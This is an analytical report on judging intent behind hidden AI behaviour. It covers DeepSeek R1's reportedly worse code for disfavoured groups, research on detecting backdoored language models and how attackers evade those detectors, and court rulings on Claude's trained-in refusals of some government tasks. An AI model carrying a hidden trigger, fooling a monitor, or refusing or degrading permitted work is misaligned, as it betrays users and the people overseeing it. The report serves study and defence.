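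It is harder to say whether anyone concealed the weakness. A refusal is obvious, but a customer who can't read code has no way to notice a missing login check, and R1's praise for its own PayPal program made the flaws even harder to notice. Models often overrate their work, so that praise isn't evidence of a cover-up. DeepSeek could have concealed the weakness only if it knew about it, and no published evidence shows that it did before CrowdStrike's tests.

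People who use a coding assistant accept that it makes mistakes, but they haven't agreed to it making more of them for a bank in Tibet, and the bank's customers haven't agreed to any. Chinese law gives DeepSeek a reason to restrict what R1 says about Tibetan independence, but no obvious reason to leave passwords unprotected.

The refusals and the insecure code probably differ in intent. DeepSeek very likely meant R1 to avoid subjects that Beijing restricts, even if it didn't plan for the model to refuse ordinary programming work. Deliberate sabotage of the code is possible, but a saboteur would presumably want something more dependable than a few extra mistakes per hundred programs, and would have little reason to treat the Islamic State worst. An accidental association explains the published figures better. Even so, DeepSeek has had public notice of the possible problem since 2025 and is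 better placed than any of its users to find out whether it is real.

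## What an examination of a model can show about intent

DeepSeek can check how it trained R1, but almost everyone else has only the weights and the model's answers. Researchers can now find some kinds of hidden behaviour from the weights alone, but it is much harder to tell whether somebody put it there on purpose.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft to find backdoors that a scan for program code would miss. The scanner needs the model's files but no information about the trigger, the payload or the training data. It relies on three signs.

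One sign of a backdoor is leaked training text. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that models with backdoors often reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model's continuation often contains the trigger.

Another sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much earlier words affect later ones. When the trigger is present, its words mostly affect one another and have very little effect on the rest of the request. A chart of the attention then shows two separate triangles instead of one.

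The last sign is a collapse in the variety of the output. A model that starts a poem about joy has many possible next words, but a trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves only one. Entropy measures this variety. For next words with probabilities p, it is −Σ p·log₂ p, which is about 10 bits when 1,000 words are equally likely and zero when one word is certain.

The scanner collects text from the model under 510 different settings, picks out phrases that recur and cuts them into short candidates. It gives each candidate a score,

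L = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention that the request pays to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, D reflects how likely the model's usual answer remains, and the Greek letters are fixed weightings. A low score is suspicious. The scanner then adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary requests, such as a question about the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm.

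An examination doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models usually respond to approximations of it. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code, or 87% overall. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one was nearly flagged because a harmless phrase about a biology degree made its answers unusually similar. In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the list of candidates did not include the trigger. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the payload over the trigger.

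The team made 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, using two designs, so the 87% may not hold for other attacks. Microsoft warns that the method works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers planted as ownership fingerprints. It also says the method can't examine a model that a company offers only as an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), who propose a different detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of leaked training text in a backdoored model of their own.

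Other methods have similar gaps. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, along with clean versions for comparison, and concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Three automated searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are real weaknesses that nobody had planted. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers one by one did recover the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the team had included it among the candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger that depends on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

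Even a correct alarm doesn't establish intent, because a well-meaning developer may include poisoned data by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Microsoft says that "benign failures" can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

The team accidentally created a trigger of its own. Its first design followed *Sleeper Agents*, with one year in the prompt for safe code and another for flawed code. When the prompt contained no year, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40% to 70% of cases. The "safe" year was supposed to represent normal conditions, but it had become a second trigger that made the code better. The team then removed that year from the design. An outsider who found this trigger in a published model could not have told from the weights that it was a side effect.

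### Asking a model to explain itself

Some companies use language models as classifiers, for example to label messages as toxic or harmless, and ask for a reason with each label. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) use these reasons to look for backdoors without access to the model's weights. If a trigger has changed the label, the stated reason may have little to do with the text.

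Suppose a film review complains of wooden acting and a senseless plot, and a trigger makes the classifier call it positive. The classifier might explain that the reviewer enjoyed the uplifting performances, using words that appear nowhere in the review. Liu and Zou measure this as

drift = 1 − max(shared words, similarity to the closest clause),

where "shared words" is the fraction of the explanation's meaningful words that also occur in the input. They set the threshold using 256 clean examples and send anything above it to a human reviewer.

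The check worked well against attackers who hadn't prepared for it. Without the check, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. With it, at most 1.9% of triggered inputs got through with that label in four of the five tasks. In the fifth task, sorting news stories by topic, one attack on one model still succeeded half the time. The check rejected at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

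An attacker can also train the model to give convincing explanations. In the news task, 69% to 92% of triggered inputs then passed the check, even with a threshold meant to reject 10% of clean inputs. A second, more demanding check reduced this to between 46% and 63%. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

This method judges individual inputs, so it can stop a bad decision without determining whether the whole model is compromised. It can't distinguish sabotage from accident. A classifier that had learned a shortcut by accident might give equally poor reasons, though Liu and Zou did not test this. Training a model to invent good reasons for the attacker's labels would be strong evidence of intent, but it would also make the backdoor harder to catch.

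*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. That could help an investigator find the backdoor, but such a model may still contain no information about who planted it.

### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

A model learns which patterns in its training data go with which answers, and a backdoor trigger is one such pattern. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary pattern without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

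Two experiments with models that recognise objects in photographs demonstrate this. In the first, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone, so each altered picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat. The model learned to associate hats with cats, and adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed it towards answering "cat". In the second, they changed nothing in the training data and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model label the whole picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers have a similar effect for deer.

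Suppose one developer pastes hats onto photographs of cats to plant a backdoor, and another happens to collect photographs from people who dress up their cats. If the two collections are identical, the same training procedure can produce the same weights. Any test of intent that depends only on the weights must then give the same result for both models, and it will be wrong about one of them.

Tao and colleagues found accidental triggers in 54 models from trusted sources, so the problem isn't confined to invented cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, devotes a separate part to such "natural vulnerabilities". *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) similarly shows, in theory, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and leave the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one.

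Planted triggers in language models can also work through components the model ordinarily uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines the Gaperon models, whose developers openly planted triggers that switch the output language. It compares the attention components that process the trigger with those that normally handle the output language. The overlap between the two sets, measured as the number of components in both divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If the sets are the same size, each shares about 31% to 60% of its components with the other.

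*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features didn't necessarily control the change of language, so an investigator could find a reliable sign of a trigger without finding what produces the behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues, however, found that their backdoors worked through different mechanisms from jailbreaks, which helped them discard false triggers. This difference may eventually help to separate planted weaknesses from some natural ones, but they assumed that the investigator already knows what kind of harmful behaviour to look for.

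### Which assumptions restore the difference

Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences already depend on assumptions, and that each fails if its assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned examples look different inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can train around it |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A hat can be any size |
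| Learning the trigger doesn't help on clean data | The poisoned examples may have correct labels |
| Useful natural features appear in more examples than an attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature after training on k examples that have it. The strength of the feature is then

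s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example helps. To estimate this for every feature at once, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of a set of small pictures. They then removed the training examples that seemed to carry the strongest feature. In one test, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 87% to 85%.

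This rule is useful for cleaning data, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of tampering, because every collection has a strongest feature even if nobody planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one, since the natural feature would make a more effective trigger. The method also requires the training data.

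To infer intent, an investigator has to assume something about what innocent training data could contain. Ordinary text is very unlikely to teach an agent to start uploading passwords on a certain date, but it contains plenty of hostile opinions of politicians. Examining the weights can therefore provide much better evidence of deliberate theft than of a deliberate slant.

The results of Haselhorst and colleagues illustrate how hard slants are to detect. They train a public model that they presume is clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Any hidden behaviour should then appear as a large remaining difference between the two models. In eight models with backdoors, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China scored 5.0 for a Qwen model and only 0.9 for a DeepSeek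 model.

A backdoor that makes a model quote the villain of the Harry Potter books received one of the highest scores, 204. Chinese companies very probably restrict political answers on purpose, yet those restrictions produced a much weaker signal than this harmless backdoor. The score seems to depend on how sharply a behaviour differs from the model's other behaviour, which is little evidence of whether anyone intended it. A Llama model didn't show the same jump on Chinese politics, which suggests that the difference came from the Chinese models' later training. But Haselhorst and colleagues state that such a comparison "cannot establish intent".

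### Deniable backdoors in ordinary software

Investigators of ordinary software also have trouble establishing intent, even though they can read the code. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) applies the term only to a mechanism that passes three tests: intent, consent and access. By that definition, a technical examination can't confirm a backdoor unless it establishes intent.

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) examines how much intent code reveals. It divides a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state that lets the attacker do things that should be off limits. The important question is how the program gets from the trigger to the payload.

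Suppose a router's software compares the visitor's name with a secret word and skips the password check if they match. Somebody must have written that comparison, so Thomas and Francillon call it an intentional backdoor. All eleven real backdoors in their main list are of this kind, and Thomas and Francillon hold the makers responsible. The makers often say such code was left over from testing. That could be true, and it would be a reason to doubt that they meant harm, but somebody would still have written the code deliberately.

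Now suppose the login program copies the visitor's password into a space that is too small. A very long password then overwrites other parts of the computer's memory and may give the visitor control. Programmers introduce this flaw by accident, but someone could also do so on purpose, and the two cases are technically indistinguishable. Thomas and Francillon call the flaw a deniable backdoor if evidence from outside the code suggests it was deliberate, and an accidental vulnerability if nothing does.

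Some flaws fall in between. If the program uses the faulty login routine only for visitors who give one secret name, the flaw looks much less like an accident. A model's trigger may offer a similar clue. If an exact phrase works every time and close variants never do, somebody may have trained the model to ignore near misses so that the backdoor would stay hidden. But a trigger that also responds to variants can still be deliberate, as many of the backdoors that Microsoft's team planted were.

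Weights contain no written comparison that an investigator could point to, so even a backdoor that its maker planted with great care resembles the deniable kind. The flaws that CrowdStrike reported in code written by R1 are deniable both because each is a common programming mistake and because the weights don't record why R1 makes it more often for some customers.

### How many alarms would be real?

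As with malicious files, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when backdoors are rare. Let p be the share of models that have one, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Take a platform with a million models and suppose that 100 of them have backdoors. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has a reliable count of backdoored models. If a scanner catches 87%, as Microsoft's did in its tests, it finds 87 of them. The rest depends on the false-alarm rate:

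| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 87 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 87 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 87 | 47% |

Microsoft's test found no false alarms, but 13 clean models are far too few to choose between these rows. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time, and it would raise about 200,000 false alarms on this platform. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the team would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Clean models can also contain real anomalies, which led the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) to label clean models "suspicious", though it reserved "backdoored" for stronger evidence.

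A scanner can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Microsoft's scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so an analyst can try it and discard many false alarms. An alarm is also more likely to be real if there was already reason to suspect the model. If a company's other evidence puts the chance that a model has a backdoor at 10%, an alarm from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate raises that chance to about 91%.

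But "real" here means only that the model has a backdoor. Two of the models Microsoft's team caught came from Hugging Face, where their uploader had put "backdoor" in their names. A scan of the whole platform would correctly flag them, along with other research models and perhaps some ownership fingerprints, so the share of alarms that lead to an attacker would be lower than any figure in the table.

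### Evidence outside the weights

Provenance can show when a behaviour appeared and who had the model at the time. If a copy of a well-known model has a trigger and the original doesn't, the original developer is probably not to blame. Thomas and Francillon recommend comparing versions of a program in this way and asking whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. They add that a change log can show exactly when a backdoor was added and who wrote it, and cite a failed attempt to backdoor Linux in 2003. A log can point to the wrong person if an intruder used somebody else's account. For a model, the log would also have to cover the training data, since one training run can change billions of weights.

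A developer can digitally sign a model file with a secret key, which lets anyone check whether the file has changed since. A valid signature makes later tampering unlikely, unless somebody stole the key. It doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Poisoned web pages in the training data could already have affected the weights, and a developer who planted a backdoor could still sign the file.

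Training records are the best evidence of how a behaviour got into a model. Several hundred documents that pair the same rare phrase with the same strange output would be hard to explain innocently, and their source would help show whether an outsider or an employee was responsible. If a model favours one company, the records might include an instruction to write favourable answers about it, which would prove intent, or just thousands of ordinary reviews that happen to favour it. But the person under suspicion may control the records, and Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. Missing records prove little by themselves, because many honest developers keep their data private.

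Asking who benefits can help investigators decide where to look, but it can't show that anybody acted. Almost any slant helps someone, and a company's rival could plant crude praise of the company to embarrass it. Motive is stronger evidence when only one party could use what the payload does, such as sending files to a server that only that party controls. Even then, the server may belong to someone whose own computer was hacked.

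How a developer responds to a reported flaw shows more about its intent from then on than about its intent beforehand. An honest developer and a guilty one might both apologise, blame a leftover test and release a fix. A developer acting in good faith can do more, such as letting outsiders inspect the training records or explaining how the behaviour arose in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Silence is weak evidence, particularly if the original finding is in doubt. DeepSeek didn't answer a reporter's questions about CrowdStrike's results, but independent researchers failed to reproduce those results. If DeepSeek were to confirm the flaw in its own tests and then release another model with the same flaw and no warning, it could no longer say it didn't know about the flaw.

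## Motive or effect: two US courts on whether built-in restrictions are a supply-chain risk

Anthropic says openly that it means Claude to refuse some requests, so nobody needs to examine the model's weights to establish that intent. In 2026 two US courts considered whether a supplier that openly restricts its product, for reasons it thinks are good, can be a "supply-chain risk". A judge in San Francisco decided that Anthropic was not one under one statute, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion under another.

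### From a contract negotiation to a security label

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used versions made for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed some offensive work, such as cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

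In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the designation would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while compelling the company to supply it would imply that it is essential.

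Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from its "two narrow exceptions".

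The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

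Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March.

### The two definitions, phrase by phrase

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern about attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to federal agencies more widely. The two definitions of supply-chain risk look similar on first reading.

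| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Named acts | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same, plus "extract data" |
| Other acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | A national security system | Information technology products |
| Stages | Design to maintenance | Design to retirement |
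| Result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

An American supplier with a security clearance is plainly a "person", but it is hard to call it an "adversary". To "subvert" a system is to work against it, but "manipulate" need not imply ill will, as when a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls. The words for the result differ in a similar way. A system that declines one task as designed has arguably not been degraded, but somebody has controlled how it works.

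Both sides can base an argument about motive on the wording of § 4713. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the items before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" covers only manipulation that is hostile, as sabotage is. A broad reading of the phrase would also make "maliciously" nearly redundant, because innocently adding an unwanted function would count as manipulation anyway.

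The government can answer that Congress applied "maliciously" to one act and could have applied it to all of them. A person can also extract data for many reasons, and Congress did not specify which ones count. Both definitions cover what somebody "may" do, so the government does not have to wait for a supplier to do it.

### San Francisco: covert acts, not open disagreement

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 aims at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Senate report on the law referred to counterfeit or malicious code, and the Department's own 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

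Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that restrictive terms would give Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the Department would be running a black box "controlled by a hostile party". Judge Lin rejected the first argument, reasoning that a contract position is not sabotage.

The second argument could in principle satisfy the statute, since a hostile developer could plant a backdoor. But the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had unusual access, and undisputed evidence showed that the company could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it, or see the Department's prompts. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted. Judge Lin found no reason to suspect that a company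 that had argued openly for months, and had offered to help the Department switch to another supplier, would secretly sabotage its product.

Judge Lin also found that the Department had skipped safeguards in the law. An official must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives the Department considered. In his letters, Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available but discussed no alternatives. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Judge Lin stressed the Department was free to do.

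Some of the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. This is persuasive evidence that the Department did not sincerely fear sabotage. It is weaker evidence that relying on Claude was safe, since a buyer may keep negotiating in the hope of removing a risk.

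### Washington: "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*"

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by § 4713. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. He also relied on a recent dispute about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

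The majority did not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated its design to deny a use. In the majority's words, the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the result.

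Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Using the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, she concluded that the statute addresses "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her test requires both hostile purpose and deception, and Anthropic's published restrictions involve neither.

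She also objected that, under the majority's definitions, a contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the Department considers unreasonably restrictive presents "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article". Laws about risk normally require officials to estimate how likely something is, but under this reading officials need only look at the contract.

Intent and motive are separate questions in this case. Anthropic intends Claude to refuse certain requests, just as a saboteur intends a system to fail, so asking whether somebody meant the behaviour doesn't distinguish Anthropic from a saboteur. Computer-crime law usually also requires that the act was unauthorised. Judge Henderson's reading requires hostility and deception as well as intent, while the majority's requires neither hostility nor deception and leaves the Department to judge whether the effect endangers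 national security.

The two statutory rulings can both be right, because the statutes differ. Judge Lin's reading of § 3252 has strong support in the words "adversary" and "subvert", which the corresponding part of § 4713 lacks. The D.C. Circuit's question about § 4713 was harder, because "any person" broadens who can create a risk but doesn't settle what kind of act Congress had in mind. The majority's reading also makes "maliciously" nearly redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about, though he accepts that legislative history can't decide a case alone.

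### Why the effect might be enough

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic isn't hostile. People who depend on a system during a military operation are in the same danger if it stops working, whether its maker was bribed, careless or following a principle. Even rare refusals could matter. If a model refused one legitimate request in 1,000 and an operation required 500 requests, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

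The buyer also can't read the weights to see what the model will do. Justice Department lawyers told the court in San Francisco that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Research on backdoors supports this claim up to a point. Researchers trained agents to start stealing credentials in a certain year, and those agents did their ordinary work as well as clean ones, so a normal acceptance test would probably have passed them.

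Testing also has to start again with every new version. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but when it supplies a better one, the new weights completely replace the old ones. A buyer that wants to keep up with other armed forces will soon have to replace the version it has tested.

The restrictions also raise the question of who decides in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Anthropic could fairly regard this as flexible, but a commander would more likely see an operation that depended on reaching a private company and getting its agreement.

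The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that if a supplier can cut off a technology the military relies on, change it or attach conditions to its use, operations are at risk whether or not the supplier means harm. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, and it argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

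An effect test has worked well elsewhere. A person who finds that a model file connects to a stranger's computer should delete it without waiting to learn whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it. The government can say it is being equally cautious and isn't accusing Anthropic of a crime. Judges also have good reason to hesitate before overruling the military on such a question. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

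### Any supplier with terms of use

The majority's reading is a problem because nearly every software supplier limits what customers may do. Suppose a mapping company sells a licence for 1,000 computers and its program won't start on the 1,001st. The company has controlled how its product operates in order to decline to allow a use, which satisfies the dictionary meanings the majority adopted. Its motive is to get paid, but that doesn't matter under this reading.

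AI suppliers are even more exposed, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government's purchasing guidance on "woke AI" asks vendors for an acceptable use policy, and an official who relied on the effect test alone could use that policy as a starting point for finding a supply-chain risk.

The majority's reading leaves some limits in place. The head of an agency must find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can delay both in an emergency. The supplier can also go to court, where a secretary who excluded the mapping company over its licence fee ought to lose.

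How much these limits protect a supplier depends on how closely judges examine the findings. CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" on matters of national security. If judges also defer on necessity, the definition is the main restraint on the secretary, and a broad definition restrains very little. Judge Lin made a similar argument about § 3252, writing that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

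The Department could also act on its worries without a designation, by buying from another supplier. A designation goes further by keeping the supplier out of products that other contractors build for the Department and by publicly labeling it a danger. The Department may need to keep the supplier out of those products, because a contractor could put Claude inside a larger system. The government made this argument in San Francisco, but Judge Lin found no mention of it in Michael's memorandum and thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors.

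The second consequence is financial. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the designation and the accompanying orders, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Few of those customers would have read the definition in § 4713, and someone who hears "supply-chain risk" is likely to think of tampering. The majority did not find that any tampering had occurred.

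### Contract terms, trained-in refusals and feared tampering

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different things as one restriction.

The two bans that started the dispute were contract terms. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the usage policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not technically enforce or directly monitor. If the Department had broken it, Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have stopped the model the Department already had. A contract term can still hinder an operation, because officials and contractors may hesitate if they think they are breaking it. The remedy is to negotiate a clearer term or choose another supplier.

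Trained-in refusals are part of the weights, so they can stop a task even when the contract permits it. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. These principles could lead a model to refuse surveillance work that nobody specifically told it to refuse. DeepSeek's R1 gives some reason for concern, since its reluctance to discuss Falun Gong seems to have spread to ordinary programming for the group.

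However, Judge Lin's account of one refusal makes the problem look manageable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice. A buyer can look for such refusals in advance by trying the tasks it cares about. If a model refused one request in 1,000, a tester who made 5,000 realistic requests would expect about five refusals.

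Of the three, only tampering would clearly satisfy both statutes if it happened. The government suggested that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect Anthropic's own moral judgments. That would be a backdoor or a planted slant, and ordinary tests might miss it. But there was no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, and other software suppliers could do the same.

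The government changed its account of this threat during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude or alter it in the middle of an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that the threat was model poisoning and that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

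The distinction matters because signing a contract that permitted all lawful uses would hardly have deterred a company willing to poison a model in secret. Judge Lin took the government's argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the terms. The government could cite the refusal as a sign of how strongly Anthropic felt, and so how far it might go, but only as weak evidence, because a company planning to deceive a customer would have found it easier to sign.

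The D.C. Circuit's strongest ground is therefore the refusals trained into the model, because they had actually stopped tasks. They are also the part of the dispute that the contested contract term would have fixed least, unless the Department also asked Anthropic to retrain the model.

### The government's own motive

Anthropic also claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, so both courts had to examine the government's motive as well. They disagreed about that motive, although they were considering the same events.

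The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for restrictions since its founding, yet in July 2025 the Department included it in a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after he refused the contract term. The majority did not defend Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but it thought his complaint was essentially about the contract.

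Judge Lin pointed out that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble. In her view, the change in early 2026 was that the argument became public. Hegseth announced the designation the day after Amodei published his refusal. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and public criticism, so the timing fits either explanation. The memorandum is better evidence, but it supports each court only in part, because Michael cited both the contract terms and the publicity. The outcome therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Judge Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech. The majority looked for proof from Anthropic that the speech was the cause, and found none.

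The courts also split on procedure. Judge Lin held that the government had to hear Anthropic before imposing the measures. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the Department skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Judge Lin's. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* names former CIA director Leon Panetta among those who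 urged the court to agree.

The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, particularly when the current case involves military purchasing.

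The exclusion under § 4713 stands until the full court acts, even though Judge Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the § 3252 designation set aside. The government had also appealed her earlier temporary order in Anthropic's favour, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full court adopts Judge Henderson's reading, the Department would need evidence of hostile and deceptive conduct to use § 4713 against a supplier, but it could still decide not to buy Claude.
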